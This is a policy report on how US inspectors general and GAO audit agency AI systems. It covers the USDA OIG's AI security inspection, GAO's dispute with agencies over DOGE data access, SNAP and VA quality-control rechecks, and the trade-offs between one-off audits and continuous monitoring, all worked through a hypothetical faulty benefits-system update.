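The March draft of GSA's AI contract clause gave contractors 72 hours to report a confirmed or suspected security incident to the contracting officer and the government's cybersecurity agency, according to Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm. Contractors would also have had to send daily updates until they resolved the incident and keep the technical evidence for at least 90 days. PubKGroup, a contracting news service, reported that the June draft kept a 72-hour deadline. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) add that the June draft's requirements would apply to the developer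 of the underlying model, even if that company had no direct contract with the government.

These terms suit a data breach better than a bad update. Version 2.4 leaked no data, so the vendor could reasonably say no security incident had occurred. Even with a broader definition, the agency would have to report the errors, because it holds the case files and runs the rechecks, and the vendor might not otherwise know about them.

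The reporting system would also need a definition of an incident that covers harm spread across many people. Rao and colleagues found that incident databases use different criteria, that people disagree about what an AI incident is, and that organizations have little incentive to report one. They also cite researchers who ask how a reporting system can capture harm to thousands of people that isn't visible in any single case. Each wrong denial in week 10 looked like an ordinary mistake, so a form for describing one event would not have revealed the pattern.

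The benefits agency could solve this by treating any crossed threshold as an incident. Within 72 hours of the alarm, it would send a one-page report to OMB, its inspector general and other agencies using the product. The report would give the version number, the error rates before and after, the estimated number of people affected and what the agency had done in response. It could leave out claimants' names and the vendor's code. Another agency about to install version 2.4 could then test it on pay stubs first.

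## How inspectors general and GAO audit agency AI

An inspector general who received that one-page report on version 2.4 could open an audit, collect the log and case files, and publish the results. But neither the inspector general nor GAO could order the agency to return to version 2.3. Both offices work by gathering and publishing evidence, so their influence depends on whether agencies hand over records and whether anyone acts on the findings.

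### What the law lets each office do

The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives an inspector general access to all of the agency's records unless Congress has expressly said otherwise. The agency head normally cannot stop an audit. In a few departments, including Defense and Homeland Security, the secretary can block one on grounds such as national security but must then explain the decision to Congress.

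An inspector general can also subpoena documents from people and companies outside the government, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. This power is useful for auditing AI because contractors supply so much of the AI that agencies use. Even if the benefits agency's contract gave it no right to see how the vendor had tested version 2.4, its inspector general could demand the test results. But most inspectors general cannot force a vendor's engineers to answer questions, so they may get the documents without anyone to explain them.

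Inspectors general report to Congress twice a year and list the recommendations that the agency has not yet carried out. For a particularly serious problem, an inspector general can write to the agency head, who must pass the letter to Congress within seven days. Inspectors general rarely send these letters, but it would be reasonable to send one if a faulty update caused an AI system to wrongly deny benefits to 600 more people a week.

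GAO has a similar right to records across nearly all of the executive branch, with exceptions for some intelligence work. If an agency holds back a record, the comptroller general, who heads GAO, can formally demand it in writing, and the agency has 20 days to answer. GAO can then report the refusal to Congress and, after another 20 days, sue. The president or OMB's director can block a suit over certain records, such as internal deliberations, by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations.

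GAO has been reluctant to go to court. It sued Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002 for records of an energy task force, and the judge dismissed the case because the comptroller general lacked standing. Congress reaffirmed GAO's right to sue in a 2017 law, which should help GAO establish standing if it sues again.

Agencies have no legal duty to carry out recommendations from inspectors general or GAO. According to the Niskanen Center, a think tank, agencies periodically report on their progress, and the auditors keep asking until they are satisfied and close the recommendation.

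### From choosing a subject to closing a recommendation

GAO writes the government's auditing standards, which auditors call the Yellow Book. Inspectors general use them too, but can also carry out inspections and evaluations under the Blue Book, a shorter and more flexible set of standards.

Much of GAO's work begins with a request from Congress or a requirement in a law. Inspectors general have more freedom to choose what they audit, and usually decide based on hotline complaints, requests from Congress and their own assessment of risks. Auditors may never examine a system that nobody has complained about or listed in an inventory.

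The auditors then set an objective and choose their criteria. They collect documents, data and interviews until they have what the Yellow Book calls "sufficient, appropriate evidence". A full finding has four elements, and for the benefits system the auditors might fill them in like this:

| Element | Hypothetical finding |
|---|---|
| Criterion: what should happen | The agency's monitoring plan requires a review if staff find wrong denials in more than 4% of rechecked claims. |
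| Condition: what did happen | Staff found wrong denials in 5% of rechecked claims in week 10, and nobody had started a review by week 12. |
| Cause | The vendor installed version 2.4 without a test by the agency, and the weekly report went only to the head of the claims program. |
| Effect | The system wrongly denied about 600 more people each week. |

The agency reads a draft of the report and replies in writing. It can correct mistakes, dispute the findings or promise to fix the problem by a certain date, and the auditors usually publish the reply with the final report. They then follow up on each recommendation.

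The auditors' criterion in this example is the limit the agency set for itself. M-25-21 sets no maximum error rate, so without that limit the auditors would have struggled to show that a 5% error rate broke any rule, though they could have criticized the agency for not having a limit.

### GAO's framework as a set of criteria

Auditors who need more detailed criteria can use the AI accountability framework that GAO published in June 2021, after a forum with experts from government, industry and nonprofits. Its four parts are governance, data, performance and monitoring. GAO describes governance as setting up processes to manage, operate and oversee a system. The data part covers quality, reliability and whether the data represent the people concerned. Performance means producing results that fit the program's objectives, and monitoring means keeping the system reliable and relevant over time.

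Each part lists practices an agency should follow, with questions for auditors to ask and procedures for checking the answers. The part on monitoring is the most useful for a system already running. An agency should plan its monitoring, decide in advance how much drift it will accept, and document the results and any corrections. It should also keep checking whether the system is still useful, and set conditions for expanding it to new uses.

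At the benefits agency, an auditor would ask to see the 4% limit, the weekly counts and the decision that followed the week-10 report. The framework does not supply the limit, and no single limit would suit every use, because an error rate that is tolerable for sorting mail would be terrible for cutting off someone's income. The framework is also voluntary. An auditor can treat it as good practice, but an agency that falls short has not necessarily broken a rule, so M-25-21 and the agency's own policies are stronger criteria where they apply.

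### The Agriculture Department inspection

The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, dated May 12, 2026, is a good example of an inspector general examining AI across a whole department. The inspectors set out to determine whether the Department of Agriculture had put in place the cybersecurity controls that federal standards require for critical AI systems. They conducted the inspection under the Blue Book, working remotely from July 2025 to March 2026.

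The auditors started with the department's 2024 inventory, which listed 82 AI use cases in operation, because the 2025 inventory did not come out until January 2026. Before anyone uses an information system, the department's rules require an authorization to operate, which is a senior official's written decision that the security risks are acceptable. Of the 82 use cases, 73 had gone into operation without one. The other nine had authorizations, but two lacked the required paperwork in the department's tracking system.

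The inspectors also checked seven requirements from M-25-21. The department had met four: it had appointed a Chief AI Officer, written a compliance plan, released an AI strategy and published an inventory. A central office can satisfy most of these by appointing someone or publishing a document. The department had not updated its policies to cover AI or written a policy on generative AI, and it had missed the April 2026 deadline for the minimum risk practices.

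To check whether the department was identifying its high-impact AI uses, the inspectors picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested they might be high-impact. They asked for the documents behind each classification and found that the office of the chief information officer had not performed or documented its reviews as required. Choosing cases deliberately instead of at random, called judgmental sampling, is a sensible way to look for problems, but it cannot show what share of the 82 uses were misclassified.

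The inspectors could not confirm that 82 was the right number either. Each year the department asks the people responsible for AI uses to report them, and it relied on their answers alone. The inspectors warned that this gives a false sense of security and can hide "shadow AI", meaning AI that employees use without approval. They attributed all these problems to the department putting AI adoption ahead of security and governance.

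The inspectors discussed their results with officials on April 23, and the department's written reply, dated May 7, accepted all four recommendations.

| Recommendation | What the department agreed to do | Due in 2026 | Evidence needed to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess which uses are high-impact | Require a standard impact assessment for every AI use | September 30 | The assessment template and the new regulation |
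| Update policies to cover AI | Review its technology policies and revise them where needed | December 31 | Proof of the review and support for its decisions |
| Keep the inventory current | Add an AI checklist to every technology purchase | June 30 | A copy of the checklist |
| Assess risk and decide on authorization before AI goes on the network | Review authorized systems and new ones when someone adds AI | December 31 | A copy of the process and the related impact analysis |

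The department could complete most of this by sending in documents. A copy of the checklist would prove that the department had written one, but the inventory could still be wrong. A checklist for purchases would also not cover an employee who pastes a farmer's application into a free chatbot. The promised review of authorizations covers new systems and those already authorized, so it is unclear when the 73 uses running without authorization would get one. None of the four recommendations was to suspend any of them in the meantime.

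The inspectors interviewed officials in the chief information officer's office, read policies and checked security records. They did not test whether any of the 82 systems gave correct answers. A system with every authorization can still reject valid applications, and some of the 73 may work well.

The inspection of the Agriculture Department's AI was about security, and the inspectors did what they set out to do. Because of that limited objective, the inspection doesn't show whether the AI treats people correctly. The inspectors found missing paperwork, which is more serious than it may sound, because a department can't test AI it doesn't know it runs.

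### Audits that examine the algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the Dutch counterpart of GAO, addressed that question more directly in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Its auditors chose nine algorithms that government bodies were using and examined each one's model, data, privacy, security and management. Three met all the basic requirements. The other six had problems including weak control over performance and risks of bias, data leaks and unauthorized access. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where and when crime is likely.

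The auditors named the algorithms, so the public could ask about specific ones. They also showed that some agencies could meet the requirements, which made it harder for other agencies to call the requirements impractical. Most of the requirements concerned how well an agency controlled its algorithm, so an algorithm could pass and still make wrong decisions.

The Dutch government opened a public register of algorithms later in 2022. When the Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organizations in 2024, they reported 433 AI systems, of which only about 5% were in the register. The organizations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. So two years after a well-publicized audit, the Netherlands had much the same trouble listing its AI systems as the United States, although the survey covered experiments as well as systems in regular use.

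The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a joint guide, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, that explains how public auditors can test a model's data and performance themselves. An American inspector general could use the guide without a change in the law.

American auditors also have experience measuring results in other fields. The Niskanen Center contrasts the health department inspector general's audits, which tend to check whether an office followed its procedures, with the inspector general's evaluations. One evaluation found that fewer than one in five Medicare enrollees with opioid use disorder had received medication for it. The think tank argues that oversight bodies focus too much on compliance and should do more evaluations like this one, while keeping traditional audits for financial questions, where they work well.

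### What skills the auditors need

The most important test of the benefits system would not require an expert in machine learning. Auditors could repeat the agency's weekly recheck with experienced caseworkers from outside the claims program. If they expect wrong denials in about 5% of claims and want an estimate within two percentage points either way, the usual formula for the sample size is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

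where p is the expected error rate, 0.05, m is the margin, 0.02, and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. The answer is about 460 claims. At half an hour each, that is roughly six weeks' work for one person.

The auditors of the benefits system could learn almost nothing from a very small sample. If they drew eight claims at random and found no wrong denials, the true error rate could still be as high as 31%. Eight was enough for the Agriculture Department's inspectors because they were looking for a review process that should have left documents every time. The benefits auditors would also need to sample versions 2.3 and 2.4 separately, or the old version's better results would partly hide the new version's worse ones.

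Other tests need specialists to run the same claims through both versions, look for proxies such as postal codes, and judge whether a vendor's test was sound. Federal agencies have long been short of such people, and GAO has listed gaps in the government's science and technology skills as a high-risk problem since 2001. GAO has its own science and technology team, but a small inspector general's office may have no one qualified.

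Sharing specialists would help, and inspectors general already share some. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) trains their staff and coordinates their work. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, CIGIE asked for $1 million for a data analytics center to serve its 72 member offices. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, which operates within CIGIE and which Congress has extended through 2034, uses predictive models to flag suspicious applications for relief money. Its analysts could presumably use similar methods to look for wrongful denials.

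Auditors also use AI for their own work. Staff of the VA's inspector general used Copilot Chat in their review of the department's chat tools. The office also uses it on transcripts and questionnaires from healthcare facility inspections, according to Graham (2026), in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*. This may free some staff for harder tasks, though using AI to read transcripts faster is very different from testing a model.

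Auditors' incentives may matter as much as their skills. The Niskanen Center notes that GAO reported $62.7 billion in savings for fiscal year 2025, or $68 for every dollar of its budget, and that inspectors general together identified $65.6 billion in potential savings. Wrongly paid claims count toward totals like these once auditors find them, while wrongly denied claims look like money the government didn't spend. An office that advertises its savings therefore has less to gain from finding people who should have been paid than from finding overpayments. Auditors do investigate some failures even when doing so saves no money, such as the VA hotline for homeless veterans where 27% of calls went to an answering machine.

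### How often agencies do what auditors recommend

GAO checks whether agencies have carried out its recommendations four years after making them. In most recent years, agencies had carried out roughly three-quarters, which is a good record for an office that cannot order them to act. But the figure covers every subject GAO audits, not just AI, and four years is a long time for software, long enough that the benefits system could have changed vendors twice.

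An agency's agreement with an audit recommendation is an unreliable sign of progress. In April 2026 GAO made six recommendations to the Treasury Department's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which handles federal payments, about controls on who can see its data. The bureau agreed with three and took no position on the others. By September it had carried out none of the six, according to GAO's *DOGE* (2026). Five months is early, so this does not show that the bureau will ignore them.

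Auditors can also require more than paperwork before closing a recommendation. The Niskanen Center suggests asking agencies to show that a solution works in practice, perhaps in a briefing, instead of describing it in writing. For the benefits system, the inspector general could keep the finding open until the weekly recheck had stayed below 4% for two months. The VA reportedly made practical changes of this kind to its hotline, getting rid of the answering machine and moving more staff to the busiest hours.

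### The removal of inspectors general

On the evening of January 24, 2025, President Trump removed 17 inspectors general. The White House personnel office told them in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason specific to each person, and he gave neither.

Eight of the 17 removed inspectors general sued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* lists them as the inspectors general of the departments of Defense, Veterans Affairs, Health and Human Services, State, Agriculture, Education and Labor, and of the Small Business Administration. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote, "President Trump violated the IGA [Inspector General Act]. That much is obvious," CBS News reported. But she refused to reinstate them because the president could give the proper notice and remove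 them again 30 days later.

The case is still going. Reyes paused it until the Supreme Court had ruled on the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that the Court upheld that power in June 2026. In July, Reyes told both sides to prepare to ask for a ruling without a trial. The inspectors general had asked for their jobs back as well as back pay, and back pay now looks more realistic. Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, filed a brief supporting the government.

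The ruling leaves the notice requirement with little force, because a president who ignores it may eventually owe some back pay but can still remove the inspector general immediately. Government Executive (2025) reported that Mark Lee Greenblatt, whom the president removed as inspector general of the Interior Department, hoped the decision would lead to better protections.

In September 2025, OMB told CIGIE, the inspectors general's council, that it would not release the council's money for the new fiscal year, and the council's main website went offline. An OMB spokesperson said that inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan" and had in some cases lied to the public, according to MeriTalk's *Trump administration halts funding for federal watchdog council*. Most of the $22.5 million CIGIE had asked to spend comes from its member offices and course tuition, but OMB could still withhold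 it.

Collins and Grassley, two Republican senators who had championed the 2008 law that created the council, asked OMB to explain its decision and promptly reverse it. In November OMB released nearly $4.3 million, enough to run the council until the end of January (Nextgov/FCW, *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it*, 2025). By then the president had fired or replaced more than 20 inspectors general. A draft amendment prepared for a House committee in July 2026 would transfer the money in the council's fund and let OMB's director decide how inspectors general publish reports on their shared website (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). OMB would then have a say in how the public sees criticism of agencies that follow OMB's AI policy.

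The removals have not stopped critical work on AI. The offices at Agriculture, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration all lost their inspectors general in January 2025, and all three offices criticized their agencies' handling of AI in 2026. Career staff, who do most of the work on an audit, mostly stayed. Outsiders can't tell whether an inspector general has decided not to start an audit, or someone has softened a finding, for fear of being removed.

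### GAO's dispute over DOGE's access to data

The president can't remove GAO's staff, because GAO belongs to Congress. But agencies can refuse to cooperate with it, and several did in 2025 and 2026. The clearest case is an audit of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting project. A presidential order gave DOGE teams at many agencies broad access to unclassified records and systems.

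GAO examined which systems the DOGE teams at six agencies could use, and whether the teams and the agencies followed security rules. The 18-month audit concerned data access, but an auditor of an AI system needs the same kinds of records, such as lists of permissions, logs and proof of training. Four of the agencies reported that their teams had access to more than 23 systems holding contracts, grants, personnel files and financial data, but did not give GAO enough information to determine what team members could see or change. The Small Business Administration and the VA did not answer GAO's questions about access.

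GAO found that the agencies' evidence on security was incomplete. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau showed that six team members had received a privacy briefing and that four had finished security training, but provided no evidence for the rest. The Department of Education supplied signed rules of behavior for five of its six team members and did not respond to repeated requests for the sixth. GAO therefore could not determine whether anyone had mishandled data, and concluded only that Congress and the public had no assurance that the agencies had protected it.

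Agencies gave several reasons for withholding records. Two disputed GAO's authority, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the general counsel of one, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, argued that GAO had no power to audit at the request of a ranking member, the senior member of a committee's minority party. The consumer bureau, the Securities and Exchange Commission and Education cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. The consumer bureau also complained of an "undue burden".

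The argument about ranking members has some basis in the law, which requires GAO to evaluate a program when a committee with jurisdiction asks, and a single member is not a committee. But the law also lets the comptroller general start an evaluation without a request. If GAO could have opened the audit by itself, it is hard to see why its right to the records should depend on who suggested the subject.

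The other objections are even weaker. GAO replied that it had routinely obtained this kind of information in other cybersecurity audits and must keep it as confidential as the agency does. A lawsuit might justify care over particular documents, but it does not explain why Education could not find one signature page. The complaint about burden is more understandable from an agency that has lost many of its staff, and narrower requests would be a fair response.

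Two reports from April 2026 show how much more GAO can do with access. At the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, GAO checked 14 security controls on DOGE's use of payment systems and found that the bureau had fully implemented five. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO read the sign-in logs for the DOGE team's accounts and found that nobody had signed in between April 16 and July 25, 2025. Requests for access to five systems had lapsed because the team never collected its laptops. The lack of sign-ins cleared the board for those months, but the period began two days after an employee took allegations about DOGE to Congress, so GAO could not determine from these logs what had happened earlier.

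Agencies beyond these six have also failed to cooperate with GAO. For another review of DOGE staff, GAO asked 25 agencies for records, and ten provided nothing or answered too late, MeriTalk reported. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026) named OMB among the least cooperative agencies. In an audit of the consumer bureau, GAO had to rely on court filings, official notices and press releases. OMB had earlier called GAO's requests about frozen spending "voluminous, burdensome, and inappropriately invasive". OMB's resistance is a particular problem for AI oversight because OMB holds the inventory entries that agencies withhold from the public and the waivers that their Chief AI Officers report.

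GAO made a similar complaint in 2024, when it said the Biden administration's Education Department regularly delayed giving it information, and it needed help from members of Congress to finish its work. Some agencies also dispute the charge. A health department spokeswoman told the Daily Herald that the department had provided extensive information, including several sets of documents. GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told NOTUS that "for most of our work, we're getting what we need", and GAO's detailed reports on AI at the IRS and the Pentagon support that.

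Some agencies now deny that GAO has the right to request records. GAO could take the question to court, but it might lose again. Members of Congress could issue subpoenas, but the Democrats who requested the DOGE audit are in the minority and would need Republican votes. GAO doesn't count how many of its reviews meet with refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether refusals are becoming more common. GAO could publish a yearly list, by agency, of the records it requested and did not get, which would take little effort and require no agency's permission.

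## Recurring government audits compared with continuous oversight of AI

Most AI audits by GAO and inspectors general are one-time projects, which someone has to propose and an agency can resist. Government also runs some checks on a fixed schedule, without waiting for a complaint or a request. Inspectors general grade their agencies' information security every year. States recheck a sample of food-aid decisions every month, and lawyers at the Board of Veterans' Appeals review some draft decisions before veterans receive them. Nobody designed these checks for AI, but they have produced years of results, some of them discouraging.

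### A yearly grade for security

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires an agency's inspector general, or an outside auditor, to evaluate the agency's information security program every year. The evaluators answer a standard set of questions that OMB develops with CIGIE, the council of inspectors general. OMB and CIGIE's *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) set a deadline of August 1, 2025 for those answers. When auditors examined CIGIE's own systems in 2026, they used 20 core and five supplemental metrics, on topics ranging from how an organization governs security to how it recovers from an attack. An agency's program must reach Level 4, "managed and measurable", to be considered effective.

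The same questions can be used to evaluate very different organizations. Treasury OIG's *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026) rated that small council's program effective. EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) rated the Environmental Protection Agency at Level 4 overall and on 19 of 25 metrics. SBA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA)* found that the Small Business Administration had written its security policies but did not apply them consistently.

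The health department did worse. For HHS OIG's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services' Compliance* (2026), the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined systems from five of the department's divisions and rated its program "Not Effective" for the sixth year in a row. The department may have fixed many individual weaknesses, but the repeated ratings suggest that a poor rating alone does not make an agency improve. GAO counted 18 of 23 large civilian agencies as not effective in 2021 and 15 in 2022, according to FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation 'Mostly Ineffective'*. Agencies and inspectors general told GAO that some of the metrics were not useful.

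Audit results also come late. The Veterans Affairs inspector general published the department's fiscal year 2025 audit on July 27, 2026, almost ten months after that year ended. The department replied that the findings did "not fully reflect the current state" of its security, according to MeriTalk's *Audit Faults VA FISMA Compliance but Agency Disagrees*. The department may be right, but outsiders can't easily tell until the next audit is published, and the department can then make the same objection again.

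FISMA evaluations cover security, so the hypothetical benefits agency could earn Level 4 on every metric while its system wrongly denied 1,000 people a week. Food aid programs offer a better model for checking decisions.

### Monthly rechecks of food aid

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps people with low incomes buy food. The federal government pays for the benefits, and states decide who gets them. Each month, every state draws a random sample of households, and a reviewer interviews them again and collects new documents. GAO's *Improper Payments* reports that states review about 50,000 cases a year and that federal reviewers independently check about half of those. If a state disagrees with the federal finding, it can take the case to an arbitrator, whose decision is final.

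The Agriculture Department (USDA) uses these reviews to calculate a payment error rate, which combines overpayments and underpayments. USDA (2026) announced that the national rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion. *10 Things to Know About the SNAP PER* (APHSA, 2026), written on behalf of state agencies, points out that most of the errors are honest mistakes.

States have a financial reason to do well in SNAP's error reviews. Under a new federal law, states with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of their residents' benefits, in most cases from October 2027. A state that issues $1 billion in benefits a year could owe between $50 million and $150 million.

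The payment error rate leaves out people whom a state wrongly turned away, because they received no payment. States check a separate sample of denials and terminations. In fiscal year 2024, they found errors in 43.81% of them, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). State rates ranged from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia.

Those figures count an unclear or late notice as an error, and reviewers don't fully investigate whether the household was eligible, so they don't show that 44% of the people turned away qualified for food aid. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that favors wider access to benefits, gives a narrower figure in *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System*. In 2022, the case record did not support the state's stated reason in 17% of denials and terminations. As of 2024, states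 paid no penalty for a high error rate on denials, and the think tank argued that officials therefore put less effort into fixing those errors.

The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* lists a target error rate of 1% for denials and terminations. The state's rate the year before was 53.56%.

The new charges to states could make this imbalance worse. A state that asks applicants for more paperwork may reduce its overpayments and the amount it owes, while more eligible people give up or are denied. The benefits agency could usefully copy SNAP's monthly random sample and second review, but the payment error rate would be the wrong measure for an agency whose system is wrongly denying claims.

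### When the score becomes the goal

A state that faces penalties for a high error rate may underreport its errors instead of reducing them, as Virginia admitted doing. From 2010 it paid a consultant who trained its quality-control staff to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct or, failing that, to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. Virginia received performance bonuses for three years based on the results and later paid the federal government $7.15 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*. The Department of Justice announced that Louisiana also settled allegations involving the same consultant.

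Virginia's reviewers had objected to the methods, and the state admitted that their manager pressured and intimidated them into going along. The case grew out of a nationwide audit of SNAP quality control by the Agriculture Department's inspector general. The monthly reviews had continued throughout, but it took a separate audit to establish that they were unsound. The Agriculture Department published no error rates for 2015 or 2016 while it repaired the process. The rates it published afterward were higher, which it attributed to better measurement.

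A repeated check can fail even when nobody falsifies the results, as happened at the Board of Veterans' Appeals. The Board, part of the Department of Veterans Affairs, decides appeals from veterans who disagree with the department's decisions on their claims. For nearly 15 years, a team of full-time lawyers reviewed a random 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions. When the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the veteran received it.

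Drafts were randomly selected for review, so researchers could compare reviewed and unreviewed cases much as in a medical trial. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison using records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. The reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to the courts or how often the Board's decisions were reversed. The large sample made the estimates precise, so the study would probably have detected a substantial benefit.

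Ho and colleagues blame the program's design. The Board used the reviews both to correct errors and to produce an accuracy score. These aims conflicted because every error the reviewers recorded lowered the score. The Board was reporting 94% accuracy when the study came out. David Ames, a co-author and the Board's former quality chief, called the figure "an essentially arbitrary number", according to Medical Xpress (2019). Ho and Marcus, in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, add that the program gave Congress no meaningful measure of the Board's performance.

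Several of the weaknesses remained years later. Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, testified for GAO that the Board was sampling about 300 drafts a month and reporting 91.9% accuracy for cases under its newer appeals process. Meanwhile, the veterans' court was sending back, in whole or in part, more than 80% of the Board decisions that reached it. Both figures can be correct because veterans mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong. But about three-quarters of the recorded reasons for sending cases back concerned poor explanations, while the Board's reviewers counted only mistakes they considered "undebatable". Board officials replied that the court's standard for explanations is subjective, and that many cases come back through settlement talks before a judge examines them.

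Judges could also ignore the reviewers' advice, and the Board did not track whether they corrected the errors. One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the work. The Board had lost the original data for two of the four years that GAO examined. It generally accepted three of GAO's four recommendations but rejected the fourth, which was to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently.

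The benefits agency could easily have made the same mistake. Suppose it had told its staff to count only indisputable errors, and in week 10 they had left out eight of the 20 wrong denials because the pay stubs were blurry. They would have counted 12, too few to trigger an alarm, and the faulty version would have kept running.

The agency can guard against this by keeping two records. The weekly count would include every denial that a second caseworker would have decided differently, including debatable ones. A separate list would track each wrong denial until someone had reopened the claim and written to the claimant. A manager could do well on the second record only by correcting errors, whereas the Board did not track corrections.

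### How the three approaches differ

The table compares a single audit, a recurring audit and continuous monitoring as agencies usually carry them out.

| | One-off audit | Recurring audit | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A request, a complaint or the auditors' own choice | A date in a law or policy | The system is running |
| Frequency | Once, with follow-up on recommendations | Monthly to yearly | Daily or weekly |
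| Evidence | Documents, interviews and sometimes tests | Standard questions or a random sample of cases | Logs, rechecked cases, complaints and automatic tests |
| Independence | High if the auditors work outside the agency | High for FISMA; in SNAP, states review themselves and federal staff recheck | Low, unless outsiders check some of the work |
| Who sees the result | The agency, Congress and usually the public | The agency and its overseers, often with a public summary | Program staff, unless the agency sends it further |
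| Power to stop the system | None; auditors recommend | None directly, though a bad result may cost money | The official who runs the system can stop it |

Independent reviewers rarely have the power to stop a system. Recurring audits and continuous oversight also find different faults. A sample of cases is good for counting errors, but someone still has to trace the cause. In October 2022, Maryland's state auditor reported that the agency running the state's SNAP program had accidentally disabled a critical control in its computer system. Of 465,038 households receiving benefits, 86,479 had incomes above the federal limit, and the agency could not determine whether those households were exempt from the limit. The auditor recommended that someone independent review and approve critical programming changes.

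Outside auditors can also find errors that the agency's own reviewers share. If everyone at the benefits agency misreads the rule on self-employment income, the staff who recheck claims will approve the system's wrong denials. The weekly error count would stay low for years, until someone who understood the rule differently reviewed the cases.

### What each timetable would cost claimants

The faulty update causes 600 extra wrongful denials a week, so the total depends on how long it takes the agency to fix the fault:

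extra wrongful denials = 600 × weeks until the fix

| Timetable | Weeks until the fix | Extra wrongful denials |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly recheck | 3 | 1,800 |
| Year-end check | 42 | 25,200 |
| One-off audit on the Agriculture Department's schedule | 78 | 46,800 |

These figures assume that the number of claims and the error rate stay the same, nobody discovers the fault another way, and the fix works completely on the day the agency makes it. The first timetable allows two weeks for the alarm to go off and one week for staff to restore the old version. The second assumes that the check finds the fault and the agency repairs it on the same day, 42 weeks after the update.

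The third follows the timeline of the USDA Office of Inspector General's inspection of the Agriculture Department's AI, from the start of fieldwork in July 2025 to the last promised fixes, due on December 31, 2026. If the audit of the benefits system began on the day of the update, the auditors would publish after about 45 weeks, by which time the update would have caused 27,000 extra wrongful denials. Another 19,800 would follow while the agency worked through the recommendations. Faster audits would help, and so would a rule requiring the agency to suspend a faulty update while it prepares a permanent fix.

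The 78-week figure leaves out any delay before the audit begins, and auditors rarely start work on the day something breaks. In other respects it is probably too high. The Agriculture inspectors covered a whole department, which probably takes longer than auditing one system, and an agency head who heard in a briefing that the system was wrongly denying 1,000 people a week would probably act before the final report.

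The year-end figure could easily be too low. Ernst & Young assessed the health department's security as of July 31, 2025, and the report came out in March 2026. If managers at the benefits agency waited 30 weeks for a published report before acting, the update would cause another 18,000 wrongful denials.

An agency with good logs could find and reopen these claims, so some people would eventually get their money, but a payment that arrives 42 weeks late may not come in time to prevent an eviction.

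Compared with the year-end check, the weekly recheck prevents 23,400 wrongful denials from this one update. At half an hour per claim, rechecking 400 claims a week takes about five full-time staff. That seems worthwhile in a year with a bad update. In a year without one, the staff would find little new, and someone looking for savings would probably propose cutting their jobs.

### The case for checking continuously

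*Federal Agencies Need Continuous AI Oversight, GSA AI Chief Says* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports on remarks made at a July 2026 conference by Bill English, chief information officer and chief AI officer in the inspector general's office at the General Services Administration. English argued that yearly assessments are no longer enough for AI systems that can change significantly within weeks or months. English wanted agencies to manage AI risk continuously and to involve senior leaders and ordinary employees as well as security teams. English also argued that agencies should move quickly where the risk is low and more carefully where AI directly affects citizens.

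English was talking mainly about how agencies should manage their own systems, and did not propose that inspectors general audit them every week.

If auditors did join the weekly work, they could lose their independence. If the inspector general's staff helped choose the alarm limit and then advised the program head to keep version 2.4 running, they would struggle to write an impartial report about whether that was a mistake. Caputo also warns that auditors inside an agency may share the blind spots of the teams they review.

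The Agriculture Department deals with this problem in SNAP by limiting how closely a state's quality-control reviewers can work with the staff who run its SNAP policy. The National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways* complains that these limits stop states from reacting to errors as they happen, and that states may learn their results too late. The complaint is reasonable, but after what happened in Virginia, the department has good reason to keep reviewers away from anyone who would benefit from a lower error rate.

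The benefits agency could get most of the speed of continuous oversight while keeping its auditors independent of the program. Program staff would run the weekly recheck, and the software would send the results to the inspector general and the program head at the same time. The inspector general's staff would not choose the alarm limit or approve updates. Each week they would draw 40 of the 400 rechecked claims at random and decide them again, which would take about 20 hours. If they kept finding errors that program staff had missed, they could open a full audit.

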